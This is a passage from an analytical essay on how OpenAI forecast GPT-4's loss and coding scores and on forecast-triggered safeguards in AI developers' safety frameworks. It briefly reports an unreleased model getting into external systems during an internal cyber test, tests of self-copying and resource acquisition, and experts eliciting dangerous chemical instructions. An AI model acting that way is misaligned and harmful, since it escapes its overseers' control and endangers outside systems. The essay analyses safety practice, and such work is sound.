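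The easiest-bucket miss could also have come from parts of a problem improving at different speeds. Hu and colleagues proved that if a task has several steps, each following the formula with its own exponent, the curve for the whole task flattens as compute grows, because the slowest-improving step increasingly limits performance. Suppose a task has two steps with exponents of 0.3 and 0.1, and each adds 0.25 to the negative logarithm of the pass rate at full scale. The pass rate would be 1.0% at a ten-thousandth of the full compute and 8.3% at a thousandth. A forecaster who fitted OpenAI's formula to those two results would predict 67% for the large model, but the true figure is 61%. The same thing happens if different problems in a bucket have different exponents. However, this explanation applies to every bucket, so it doesn't show why the easiest one did worst.

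One or two problems may also have caused the whole miss. Suppose the forecast for a bucket of 25 easy problems is a typical pass rate of 98%. If GPT-4 passes each of 24 problems 98% of the time but has got worse at the last one and passes it only 5% of the time, its typical pass rate falls to 87%. OpenAI had noticed this kind of reversal on individual problems. Without results for each problem, nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right.

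A forecast that is too high is less dangerous for planning safeguards than one that is too low, because it leads the developer to prepare earlier than necessary. But the same formula produced all six forecasts, and it was least accurate on the problems where the small models should have provided the clearest evidence. Plenty of data from small models therefore doesn't guarantee a good forecast.

### Why the forecast was not of GPT-4's benchmark score

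OpenAI forecast a different quantity from the HumanEval score of 67.0% that it published for GPT-4.

A benchmark score is an ordinary average, while the exponential of an average logarithm is a geometric mean. For two problems with pass rates of 90% and 10%, the ordinary average is 50% and the geometric mean is 30%, the square root of 0.9 × 0.1. The geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary average, and the gap grows as the pass rates become more unequal. If any problem has a pass rate of zero, the geometric mean is zero.

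The geometric mean of the pass rates in a bucket doesn't determine their ordinary average. If GPT-4 passes every problem in a bucket 61% of the time, both are 61%. But the geometric mean is also 61% if GPT-4 always passes half the problems and passes the other half 37% of the time, and then the ordinary average is 68.5%. To turn the forecasts into a benchmark score, OpenAI would have needed to predict how the pass rates were spread within each bucket. It would also have needed a forecast for the 15 problems it left out, since the 67.0% score covers all 164.

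The geometric mean of the pass rates and their ordinary average can move in opposite directions. Suppose one model has pass rates of 90% and 1% on two problems, and a larger model has 60% and 10%. The geometric mean rises from 9% to 24%, but the ordinary average falls from 46% to 35%. This is an extreme case, and in practice both measures usually improve together.

OpenAI had a good reason to use logarithms. If every problem follows the formula with the same exponent, the average of the logarithms follows it too, even when some problems are much harder than others. An ordinary average of pass rates doesn't have this property. People usually quote the ordinary average, though it is harder to forecast, so someone who wants to know how often a model will succeed at a task has to convert the logarithmic forecast.

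### Test problems in the training data

A model may do well on a public benchmark because the problems were in its training data. This is called contamination. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval's problems by hand because public code already contained solutions to many existing programming exercises. They then released the problems publicly, so copies could end up in the training data of later models.

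OpenAI found that 25% of HumanEval, or about 41 problems, was contaminated. GPT-4 scored 65.58% on the remaining problems, compared with 67.0% on the full set. If exactly a quarter of the problems were contaminated, these figures imply a score of about 71% on those problems. The difference of five or six percentage points between the contaminated and remaining problems is small, and could arise simply because the contaminated ones were a little easier.

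The check was crude. OpenAI removed spaces and symbols from the text, picked three random 50-character strings from each problem, and looked for exact matches in the training data. This misses slightly reworded problems and can flag a problem because of a phrase that also appears elsewhere. The check covered only the questions, so a match doesn't show that GPT-4 had seen a solution.

Contamination can affect a forecast as well as a score. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on data containing between zero and 3,162 copies of the test problems and solutions from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Larger models benefited more from the same number of copies, and the scaling curve for test-set loss became steeper. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the advantage disappeared,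 so the models had memorised the solutions without learning to solve the problems.

If OpenAI's small models and GPT-4 had seen the same leaked problems, the forecast could have been accurate while partly predicting memorisation. If only GPT-4 had seen them, it would probably have done better than forecast, but in the easiest bucket it did worse. The effect was probably small in either case. In the MATH experiment, scores barely changed with ten copies or fewer, and training on more fresh data weakened the effect of the copies. But the largest of those models had only 344 million parameters, and a much larger model may need fewer copies to memorise a solution.

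At the average rate of contamination, about six of the 23 problems in the published bucket would have been in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI did not identify them or report how accurate the forecast was without them. Its loss forecast avoided this uncertainty because it used private code.

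## What was not predicted, and what outsiders could check

OpenAI predicted one figure for loss and six for coding in advance. Most of the results that drew attention to GPT-4 were of other kinds. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%, but it published no advance prediction of that jump.

### What the predictions left out

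| Measurement of GPT-4 | Did OpenAI report an advance prediction? | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on OpenAI's own code | Yes | A plot of the small models, the fitted curve and GPT-4 |
| Third-easiest bucket of coding problems | Yes | A plot of the same kind |
| The other five buckets | Yes | A brief comment on their accuracy |
| The 15 hardest coding problems | No | No separate result |
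| MMLU and exams written for people | No | Final scores |
| Image understanding | No | Examples and preliminary benchmark results |
| Dangerous abilities | No | Findings from tests of trained models |

Even for programming, nobody could have worked out GPT-4's results on other tests from the HumanEval forecasts alone. On LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews, GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones. Its rating on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, was below the fifth percentile.

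OpenAI left the 15 hardest HumanEval problems out of its predictions. These are the problems in the benchmark that come closest to the most important case for safeguards, where a large model can do something that small models almost never can.

OpenAI learned about dangerous abilities by testing GPT-4 after training it. More than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk tried to make the model behave harmfully. An early version gave one expert instructions for making a dangerous chemical, and OpenAI used such findings to train later versions to refuse such requests. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help, and found them ineffective at both. It could not fine-tune the model and did not have the final version, so its result was preliminary.

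In March 2023 OpenAI was still working with outside researchers to build tests for dangerous abilities that might appear in future systems. The method it had used to forecast GPT-4's coding performance requires a test that small models can sometimes pass. Many dangerous abilities had no such test yet, so OpenAI could not have made comparable forecasts for them.

### Hindsight Neglect

OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities "remain hard to predict". Its example was Hindsight Neglect, one of the winners of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find tasks on which larger language models do worse.

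Each question in the task describes a bet and its outcome, and asks whether the person was right to take the bet. Suppose Ana takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $20, which loses $88 on average. She wins the $20. The correct answer is that she was wrong to take the bet, because she should have judged it by its odds.

Before the question, the prompt includes several solved examples in which the good bets won and the bad bets lost. Judging a bet only by whether it won therefore gives the right answer in every example but the wrong answer for Ana's bet. Larger models may have done worse because they were better at picking up patterns from the examples and picked up this one.

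GPT-4 reversed the trend and did well. OpenAI noted that other researchers had recently found a similar reversal. A forecaster who extended the smaller models' falling scores would have predicted that GPT-4 would do badly. OpenAI's coding formula would not have helped, because it only allows pass rates to rise with compute. If the ability were dangerous, this would be the worse kind of mistake, because the developer would expect the model to be harmless.

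Hindsight Neglect is a limited example because OpenAI compared GPT-4 with older models it offered to customers, which differed from GPT-4 in more than compute. The small models it had built to match GPT-4 might have given an earlier sign of the reversal. The prize's organisers also selected tasks for their unusual behaviour, so the example shows that reversals happen but not how often. OpenAI does not report a forecast for this task, so the reversal was not a failed prediction.

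### What it means to register a prediction

OpenAI wrote that it had "registered" its coding predictions before GPT-4 finished training, using only information available before training began. A registered prediction is one the forecaster records before anyone knows the result. How convincing it is to other people depends on who can see the record.

A private record of a prediction stops the forecaster from misremembering it, but outsiders have to trust the forecaster about its date and contents. A public record lets anyone confirm that the prediction came before the result. With an independently checked record, someone outside the organisation also examines how the forecaster made the prediction and confirms the measurement.

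The public has only OpenAI's statement that it kept a private record of its predictions. OpenAI does not say where it registered them or who else could see them, and it mentions no public record from the time. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, so the coding predictions must have been about seven months old when OpenAI described them in March 2023. OpenAI does not use the word "registered" for the loss prediction.

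A company can create a public record of a prediction without revealing it. The company runs the document containing the prediction through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. When it later releases the document, anyone can run the same function and check that the strings match. Changing even one digit in the document would produce a different string. OpenAI could have used this method in 2022 without giving rivals any information about GPT-4's performance.

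A reliable date does not rule out that the forecaster made many predictions and reported only the best one. Suppose a team tries ten reasonable ways of fitting a curve, and each has a 20% chance of landing very close to the result by luck. If the ten were independent, the chance that at least one would do so would be 89%. Fits to the same data tend to give similar answers, so the true chance would be lower, but a reader still needs to know how many fits the team tried and how it chose among them. OpenAI describes one formula for loss and one for coding, and does not say whether it tried others.

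There are still good reasons to believe OpenAI's account. It sorted the problems into buckets using the results of smaller models, so GPT-4's results could not have influenced the sorting. It also admitted that its forecast for the easiest bucket was too high, which it would have had little reason to mention if it were inventing a success. In its list of contributors, OpenAI credits two staff members, Mo Bavarian and Benjamin Sokolowsky, as leads for capability prediction. OpenAI also wanted the forecasts to check its own engineering, and invented predictions would have been useless for that.

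### What outsiders could not check

OpenAI's plots show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's total, which is undisclosed. Readers can therefore see how far OpenAI extrapolated but not how large the small models were. Very small models may solve too few of the problems to support a forecast, so a laboratory that extrapolates by the same factor from much smaller models may get worse results.

OpenAI also gave no range of uncertainty for its forecasts. If it had forecast a 90% pass rate, a result of 82% would be consistent with a range of 80% to 95% but not with a range of 88% to 92%. Without a range, readers can't tell whether the miss on the easiest bucket was the sort of error OpenAI expected or a sign that the formula had failed. With the five missing plots, they could also have checked whether the errors were all in the same direction.

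Outsiders cannot easily measure the results either. The loss prediction was for OpenAI's private code, so nobody else can repeat the measurement. HumanEval is public, but OpenAI did not say which problems were in which bucket. OpenAI also measured GPT-4's benchmark scores before post-training, but customers received the post-trained model. Even a perfect measurement of GPT-4 would check only the end of the curve, because the small models are not public.

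OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons for withholding technical details. Its chief scientist at the time, Ilya Sutskever, told the magazine Fortune that the secrecy was mainly about competition (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*). He expected safety to become an important reason later, when models had more harmful abilities.

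Critics objected that OpenAI was no longer open. Ben Schmidt, a vice president at Nomic AI, complained that the 98-page report disclosed "nothing" about the contents of the training data. More than a year later, Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) scored GPT-4 for its transparency index. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024) gave the model zero for disclosing its training compute, its hardware, and the size and sources of its data. A compute figure rounded to one significant digit, such as 5 × 10²⁵ operations, would have been precise enough for the index.

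Competition is a reasonable ground for withholding GPT-4's total compute and the fitted constants, which would have helped a rival decide how much to spend on a similar model. It is a much weaker reason for withholding the rest. Rivals would have learned almost nothing about how to build GPT-4 from the percentage error on each bucket of a public benchmark, and little more from the number of fits OpenAI tried. Publishing these figures would have made OpenAI's forecasts far easier to judge and done the company little commercial harm.

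OpenAI said it was committed to independent auditing and planned to share more technical details with outside advisers, who would help it weigh competition and safety concerns against the scientific value of openness. It did not say whether the advisers would see its forecasting records.

### How others judged the predictions

Researchers who work on scaling have generally accepted the result and regretted the missing details. Hu and colleagues credited OpenAI with starting the study of predictable task performance but wrote that it had "not provided comprehensive details" and had not disclosed its method. The last claim is a little harsh, since OpenAI published its formula, its rule for excluding problems and an outline of its sorting procedure. But no one could repeat the work exactly from that description, so Hu and colleagues trained their own series of models and promised to release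 them.

They also reported incorrectly that OpenAI had predicted task performance with less than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. That figure belongs to the loss prediction, and applying it to the coding result makes the gap in compute between the smaller models and GPT-4 look ten times larger than it was.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners had "a clue as to the true extent" of what GPT-4 could do, and that the full range of possible misuses was therefore also unknown. The software developer Simon Willison quoted the passage on his blog. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but OpenAI had made a similar admission at launch, when it wrote that it was "constantly discovering" new tasks that GPT-4 could do with images.

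Clark's remark is compatible with an accurate coding forecast, because a forecaster can predict a score only on a test that someone has already chosen, and no one had chosen tests for many of the things people later did with GPT-4.

Lee (2025), in *OpenAI just released GPT-5—it just didn’t call it that*, wrote that GPT-4's success strengthened the belief that much larger models trained with much more compute would be much more capable. OpenAI's forecasts could not support a belief that broad. They showed that OpenAI could predict particular measurements of one model, and a forecast can be accurate whether the improvement it predicts is small or large.

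### A public forecast from before the release

In February 2023, about a month before GPT-4's release, an outsider named Stephen McAleese posted predictions about the model on an online forum, where anyone could check them. McAleese estimated how much compute and data OpenAI would use, calculated the resulting loss from published scaling laws, and converted that loss into an MMLU score using a straight line fitted to earlier models.

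McAleese forecast that GPT-4 would score 79.4%, and it scored 86.4%. McAleese considered the forecast fairly accurate because it was only 8% below the actual score. A reader objected that errors were the better measure. The forecast implied that GPT-4 would get 20.6% of the questions wrong, about 50% more than the 13.6% it got wrong.

The previous record on MMLU was 75.2%. McAleese correctly predicted that GPT-4 would set a new record, but expected a score of 79.4%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. A developer that had planned to add some protection once a model reached 85% could have wrongly concluded from this forecast that GPT-4 did not need it.

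Part of the error may have come from McAleese's assumption that GPT-4 would use about 5.6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a quarter of the later outside estimate. OpenAI knew its own compute and could measure its small models, so it should have been able to forecast more accurately. But it published no MMLU forecast to compare with McAleese's.

After the release, another forum author compared GPT-4 with curves fitted to the scores of older models on four other benchmarks. GPT-4 did better than the trend on one, worse on two and about as expected on the fourth. Its average was close to the trend. Averages over several tests are often easier to predict than individual tests because some of the errors cancel, but a developer worried about one dangerous ability can't rely on that.

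McAleese's forecast seems to have been less accurate than OpenAI's coding forecasts, but it is much easier to evaluate because its date, method and size of error are public. Its failed predictions are also public, including one that GPT-4 would accept only text.

### The promise of further predictions

OpenAI presented the 2023 forecasts as a beginning, and said in the technical report that it planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins". This would have been a stricter test, because the earlier coding forecasts covered a single benchmark and OpenAI said only that it had recorded them before training ended.

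The plan did not explicitly include publishing the predictions, so OpenAI could have carried it out in private. But OpenAI said in its launch announcement that it was expanding its work on methods to "provide society with better guidance" about future systems, and it can't do that with forecasts it keeps private.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as its largest model so far, was the obvious occasion to publish advance predictions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that the model scored 71.4% on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, and 36.7% on problems from a 2024 mathematics contest. It includes no advance predictions, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI had expected higher or lower scores. The company wrote that it was "still exploring" what the model could do, and that every tenfold increase in compute brings "novel capabilities".

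OpenAI had evidently made forecasts internally. Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, interviewed Chen a few hours before GPT-4.5's release. Chen said that OpenAI uses its earlier models to project the performance of each new one, that GPT-4.5 had performed as projected, and that the company had chosen its name to match the trend. This fits a remark by the training team, excerpted in *GPT 4.5*, that each whole number in the GPT series stands for a hundredfold increase, which would make a tenfold increase half a step.

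Two former employees told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had originally intended GPT-4.5 to be GPT-5. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent sceptic of current AI methods, called it "a nothing burger". The web notes *GPT 4.5* include the verdict that it was "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws". If OpenAI had published its projections before training, anyone could have compared them with the results. The model may have matched its projections and still disappointed people who expected more, but outsiders can't check this without the numbers.

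Comments from the GPT-4.5 training team suggest that OpenAI's forecasts were incomplete. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made summary of the team's public discussion, quotes a participant as saying that the model had nuanced abilities that were not on "anyone's bingo card". The team also said that different parts of its work had scaled in surprising ways. It was still improving its scaling-law methods, which suggests that OpenAI found forecasts useful even though they missed some of what the finished model could do.

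OpenAI relied on tests to detect dangerous abilities. In its safety report on GPT-4.5, the GPT-4.5 system card, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had run automated tests throughout training and on early post-trained versions. Such tests can give some warning before a training run ends, but only after it has started. The closest thing to a prediction was a comment on biological weapons. OpenAI judged that GPT-4.5 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and said that this "may provide a leading indicator of future developments". It did not say which developments, or when to expect them.

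According to the same system card, OpenAI gave the testing organisation METR access to an earlier version of GPT-4.5 for seven days and shared some of its internal test results. METR considers outside verification of a developer's internal results promising. An organisation in that position could also receive the developer's forecasts before training and compare them with the results, without publishing anything commercially sensitive.

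After GPT-4.5 it became less clear which training runs the promise covered. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused more on post-training. A forecast based only on the amount of pre-training would therefore have missed much of what OpenAI was changing.

OpenAI's later system cards classify models that already exist. In GPT-5's system card, OpenAI treated the reasoning version as having High capability in biology and chemistry. *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the model as the first general-purpose model with protections for High capability in cybersecurity. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also used a sample resembling real user traffic to estimate how often the model would produce forbidden content. This estimate is in a sense a prediction of how a trained model will behave in use, and OpenAI could make it only once it had the model.

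The 2023 plan does not seem to have become a regular practice, at least in public. OpenAI has published so much about these models that it is hard to rule out a registered forecast, but if one exists, it has attracted little attention.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. At that level a model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI based the announcement on preliminary tests of Astra itself. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company slowed the model's development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI may have predicted this from its smaller models, but outsiders could check that only if it published what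 it had expected of Astra before training.

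## The argument for triggering safeguards on a forecast

Astra shows what happens when a developer learns about a danger from a test. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had run the latest tests over the past few days and reached its conclusion the night before. The model already existed while OpenAI was tightening the controls around it, with isolated environments for testing, stronger encryption of the weights and limits on network access.

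A test can detect that a model has crossed a threshold only after the fact, which is too late to start building a safeguard that takes months to finish. If developers can forecast dangerous abilities as OpenAI forecast GPT-4's coding performance, they can start early enough to have the safeguard ready in time.

Secure storage and isolated test environments have to be working before a model's first test, when the developer has no results from it to go on. A developer that gets a bad result can decide not to release the model, but thieves could still steal the weights. Testing can also do harm itself. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model got into external systems during an internal cybersecurity test.

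The forecast also doesn't have to be certain. Suppose that starting a security upgrade now, instead of waiting for a test, would cost an extra $20 million, and that reaching the threshold without the upgrade would do $400 million of damage on average. Starting now is worthwhile if the chance of reaching the threshold without the upgrade is more than 20/400, or 5%, so a developer should act even if it considers that outcome unlikely. These figures are invented, but real safeguards do take resources. eWeek reported that OpenAI estimated its new monitoring would add about 20% to the compute of the work it covers.

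### The five premises

To get from GPT-4 to a commitment about safeguards, the argument needs five premises:

1. OpenAI's predictions about GPT-4 were accurate, and OpenAI made them in advance.
2. The method works for other models.
3. The method works for the abilities that could cause serious harm.
4. A forecast about the model as it leaves pre-training still describes the system people use.
5. Errors in timing are small compared with the lead time that safeguards need.

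The record supports a narrow form of the first premise. OpenAI's forecasts were close for GPT-4's loss and for most of the coding problems they covered, though outsiders must rely on the company's own account for much of this.

OpenAI could have made both forecasts before training began, but it does not report having done so. GPT-4 is therefore not an example of a developer getting the early warning that forecasts are supposed to provide.

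The second premise matters because a single success could depend on something particular to OpenAI's models or on the skill of its staff. Other researchers have tried similar forecasts with mixed results.

The third premise requires the largest extrapolation, from loss and short programming exercises to abilities such as helping a novice make a biological weapon.

The fourth premise is needed because OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance before post-training. Customers use the model after further training, often with tools and better prompts, and each of these can add abilities that the forecast did not cover.

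The fifth premise concerns dates. In the earlier example, a nine-month upgrade has to be working by the end of June, so a developer that forecasts the date correctly starts at the beginning of October. If it expects the threshold three months too late, at the end of September, it starts in January and leaves the model underprotected for three months. Waiting for the July test would leave the model underprotected for at least nine months. If the forecast is a year late, the developer plans to start the following October, but the July test prompts it to start sooner. The benefit of the forecast shrinks month by month as the error grows, and disappears once the error is about as long as the lead time.

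### Three conclusions of different strength

People who accept the same evidence about forecasting can still disagree about what developers should do with it. The boldest conclusion is that forecasts can replace tests, so a developer would release its next model untested if it expected the model to fall short of a threshold. If the forecast was too low, no test would reveal the error, so all five premises would have to hold almost always.

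None of the company policies discussed below goes that far, and neither did OpenAI's approach to GPT-4. OpenAI forecast the model's coding performance but still had experts test the model for dangerous abilities. The closest is METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers whose models lag behind the best. The template would sometimes let developers argue that their model lacks a dangerous ability by comparing its general abilities with those of a model that has already been tested. This replaces a test with an inference, but the inference is based on a tested model rather than a trend line.

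A more modest conclusion is that forecasts should add an earlier trigger alongside the tests. Let T be the date on which a test would show that a model has reached the threshold, F the date on which the developer forecasts that it will, and L the lead time of the safeguard. Work then starts on whichever date comes first:

start = min(F − L, T)

The minimum can never be later than T, so a bad forecast can start the work too soon but can't delay the safeguard beyond the date that testing alone would have set. This holds only if the developer keeps testing as before. If a reassuring forecast leads the developer to test later or less carefully, T itself will be later.

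OpenAI adopted this position in December 2023. According to AGORA's copy of the OpenAI framework, the company reasoned that many of the safeguards needed at high levels of risk, such as stronger security, "require adequate lead time to implement". For the added trigger to be justified, the five premises have to hold only often enough for the benefits of starting early to outweigh the drawbacks.

The weakest conclusion is that forecasts should inform planning, without creating any obligation. OpenAI claimed no more than this at GPT-4's launch. It called prediction important for safety and planned to do more of it, but did not promise any specific action in response to the results. By December 2025 the company was assuming that new models could pose a high risk and was strengthening them for defensive cybersecurity work, according to Coulton's report for Bloomberg Government. A company can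 make that kind of planning assumption without a scaling law.

Anthropic similarly sets dated goals for its safeguards. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a goal that the company set on 19 February 2026 because it thought it might later face more sophisticated attackers. The goal was to have, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards that was at least as good as all the outside participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic completed it on 6 October 2026.

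The work took about seven and a half months, close to the hypothetical lead time of nine months used above. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" in reaching the goal and warned that progress might be hard to predict. It overestimated the time needed by almost three months, an error on the safe side. Planning a safeguard requires forecasting how long the work will take as well as when the danger will arrive, and an error in either forecast can leave a period of danger without the safeguard.

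### OpenAI's forecast clauses

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) is the clearest attempt to use forecasts to trigger safeguards earlier. In the text that AGORA reproduces, OpenAI promised to forecast risks "so that we can develop lead times on safety and security measures" and to do "sustained research related to scaling trends for dangerous capabilities". This research would have extended the approach OpenAI used for GPT-4 to the abilities that matter most, though OpenAI did not name a formula or a test.

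Three clauses in the Governance part apply to forecasts, each using the phrase "(or are forecasted to reach)". They refer to "pre-mitigation" risk, the level of risk before OpenAI adds safeguards.

Under the security clause, "If we reach (or are forecasted to reach) at least 'high' pre-mitigation risk", OpenAI would harden its security against theft "by the time we hit 'high' pre-mitigation risk". The deployment clause has the same opening condition. If the model hit that level, OpenAI would not continue to deploy it until safeguards had brought the remaining risk down to medium.

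The clause on development applies to "critical" risk, the top level. OpenAI committed that if it reached, or was "forecasted to reach", that level of pre-mitigation risk, it would have sufficient safeguards "by the time we reach that risk level in our capability development".

These duties have the structure the argument calls for, since OpenAI must start the work when it forecasts a risk and finish before the risk arrives. But OpenAI did not define what counts as a forecast. It gave no minimum probability, time horizon or standard of evidence. If its forecasters thought the next model had a 30% chance of reaching the high level, nobody could tell from the text whether the security clause applied.

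People inside the company would have made the decision. A dedicated team would make forecasts and report every month to an advisory group, the leadership and the board. The advisory group could recommend faster security work "based on a forecasted increase in risk levels", the leadership would decide, and the board could overrule it. OpenAI promised independent audits of its test results and safeguards, but not of its forecasts, which were the least defined part of the system.

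The AI commentator thezvi argued in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that judging these risks requires extrapolation, because other people may get more out of a model than its developer can demonstrate. He proposed setting the thresholds to allow for this. A lower threshold gives some of the same protection as a forecast, because a model's test results reach it sooner.

OpenAI changed the duties in the next version, its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). If a system "appears likely to cross a capability threshold", OpenAI will start work on safeguards without waiting for a formal decision, but it no longer promises to finish them by the time the risk arrives. OpenAI still requires safeguards before it releases a model with High capability, but observed capability triggers that requirement, not a forecast.

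The old wording remains for the Critical level. Models that "have reached or are forecasted to reach" it require additional safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. If forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before its release, OpenAI will choose a version to assess during development. The main text no longer includes the promise of research on scaling trends, and it does not mention scaling laws.

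For AI self-improvement, OpenAI instead gets its lead time by using a lower capability level, High, as a warning. A model reaches High when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. By that point, OpenAI says, it must have made significant progress on the much larger safety investments it will need at the Critical level. A developer can test for the High level instead of extrapolating a score, but still has to guess how long it will have between the two levels.

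The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the new version's clearer structure but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not generally state how certain it had to be that the safeguards would work. The forecast clauses are similarly vague, since "likely" is no more precise than "forecasted".

OpenAI prepared early for the High threshold in biology but apparently fell behind on the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, it set out the safeguards, tests and security controls it was adding, before it treated GPT-5 as having High capability in that area. OpenAI had also written in April 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model became Critical. But when it announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, it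 was still using the 2025 definition. Twelve days later, eWeek reported that a new version was in preparation.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model. OpenAI may have forecast this privately, but if so, the forecast did not lead it to finish the update in time, even though it had 16 months and a clause written for the purpose.

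### METR's template

METR gives scaling laws a much larger role. In METR's template, the developer uses them to "forecast how much training compute our models would need to exceed these thresholds". This turns the GPT-4 calculation around. OpenAI knew how much compute it would use and predicted the score. Here the developer picks a score and solves for the compute. Rearranging OpenAI's coding formula gives

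C = (α / −log p)^(1/k)

where p is the typical pass rate at the threshold. With the illustrative values used earlier (α = 0.5 and k = 0.2, with GPT-4's compute set to 1), a typical pass rate of 80% would require about 56 times GPT-4's compute. If k were 0.25, the answer would be about 25 times, and if k were 0.15, about 217 times. A fairly small uncertainty in the exponent becomes a nearly ninefold uncertainty about when the developer will reach the threshold, measured in compute.

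One of the benchmarks METR suggests for its general threshold is HumanEval, so the GPT-4 precedent applies almost directly. Forecasting whether a model will reach the thresholds for dangerous abilities is much harder. To test for help with chemical or biological weapons, for example, METR suggests giving non-experts safe tasks that need similar skills and comparing how they do with and without the model. Running such a study on a long series of small models would be slow and expensive, and the weakest models might make no measurable difference.

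For developers behind the frontier, these forecasts lead only to reports. The chief executive receives periodic estimates of when the company might reach a threshold, and an outside auditor receives the scaling laws or estimates every three to six months. Stricter measures begin when a model actually reaches one of the scores or the developer specially trains it on chemical or biological data.

Developers at the frontier face a tougher rule. Before training its leading model further, a developer must make a written case, using test results, scaling laws and transcripts, that the next step won't take the model past a dangerous threshold without the necessary safeguards in place. A third party must approve the case, and the developer may train the model only as far as that approval allows.

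METR's rule reverses the burden of proof by letting a developer continue only if it has a credible forecast of safety or already has the safeguards in place. Under OpenAI's 2023 clauses, a forecast of danger triggered work on safeguards, so a developer that made no forecasts had nothing extra to do. With METR's rule, poor forecasting slows the developer down, which gives it a reason to forecast better. But METR published the template as an example draft with blanks for the thresholds, and warned that this part might not be adequate for the most advanced developers.

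### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the EU

Anthropic has used a forecast trigger for its automated-research threshold, which is a doubling in the rate of AI progress. On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its planned stock-market listing, the company announced that it now considered the threshold met. It based this on the general pace of its progress and the abilities it expected later models to have, not on anything it had seen in current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the filing with the safety report on Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In that report, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model itself had not met the threshold.

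According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, Anthropic has activated part of its scaling policy. A company can evidently apply a threshold before any single model reaches it. But Anthropic's stated basis is a broad judgement about its own progress, with no mention of a fitted curve, so the episode doesn't test the method OpenAI used for GPT-4.

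The decision may also have come late. Five days before the filing, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If so, almost four months of possible warning had passed before Anthropic made its determination.

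Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, also lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to the policy since the previous report. There can be good reasons to revise a threshold, but doing so also changes what a company's existing forecasts require. Anthropic also plans to add a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

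The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework combines a test with a short-term forecast. The company sets an alert level on its early warning tests, low enough to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of testing. When a model reaches the alert level, the company assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The trigger is an observed score, but the company has to predict how much a model could improve between tests to choose the alert level.

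Companies can follow the European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter have to forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

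The estimate does not trigger any action by itself, but another provision of the Code comes close to a forecast trigger. If a company can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon become unacceptable, it must take measures to keep them acceptable before it proceeds. The Code lets the company choose its forecasting method.

OpenAI presents its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of the safety framework that the Code requires. The chapter on assessing and reducing risk contains no estimate of when a model will reach the next tier. The closest it comes is a promise to record "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which OpenAI's reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. The full version may include such estimates, but outsiders can't use them to judge OpenAI's forecasting.

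| Policy | What a forecast leads to | Role of scaling laws |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | A duty to have safeguards ready when the risk arrives | A promise of research on scaling trends |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A duty to start work, and extra safeguards during development at the Critical level | None in the main text |
| METR's template | Documents for developers behind the frontier; a condition for further training at the frontier | Central |
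| Anthropic, 2026 | The threshold for automated research counts as met | None in the stated reasons |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | An alert level for tests, followed by a response plan | No fixed role |
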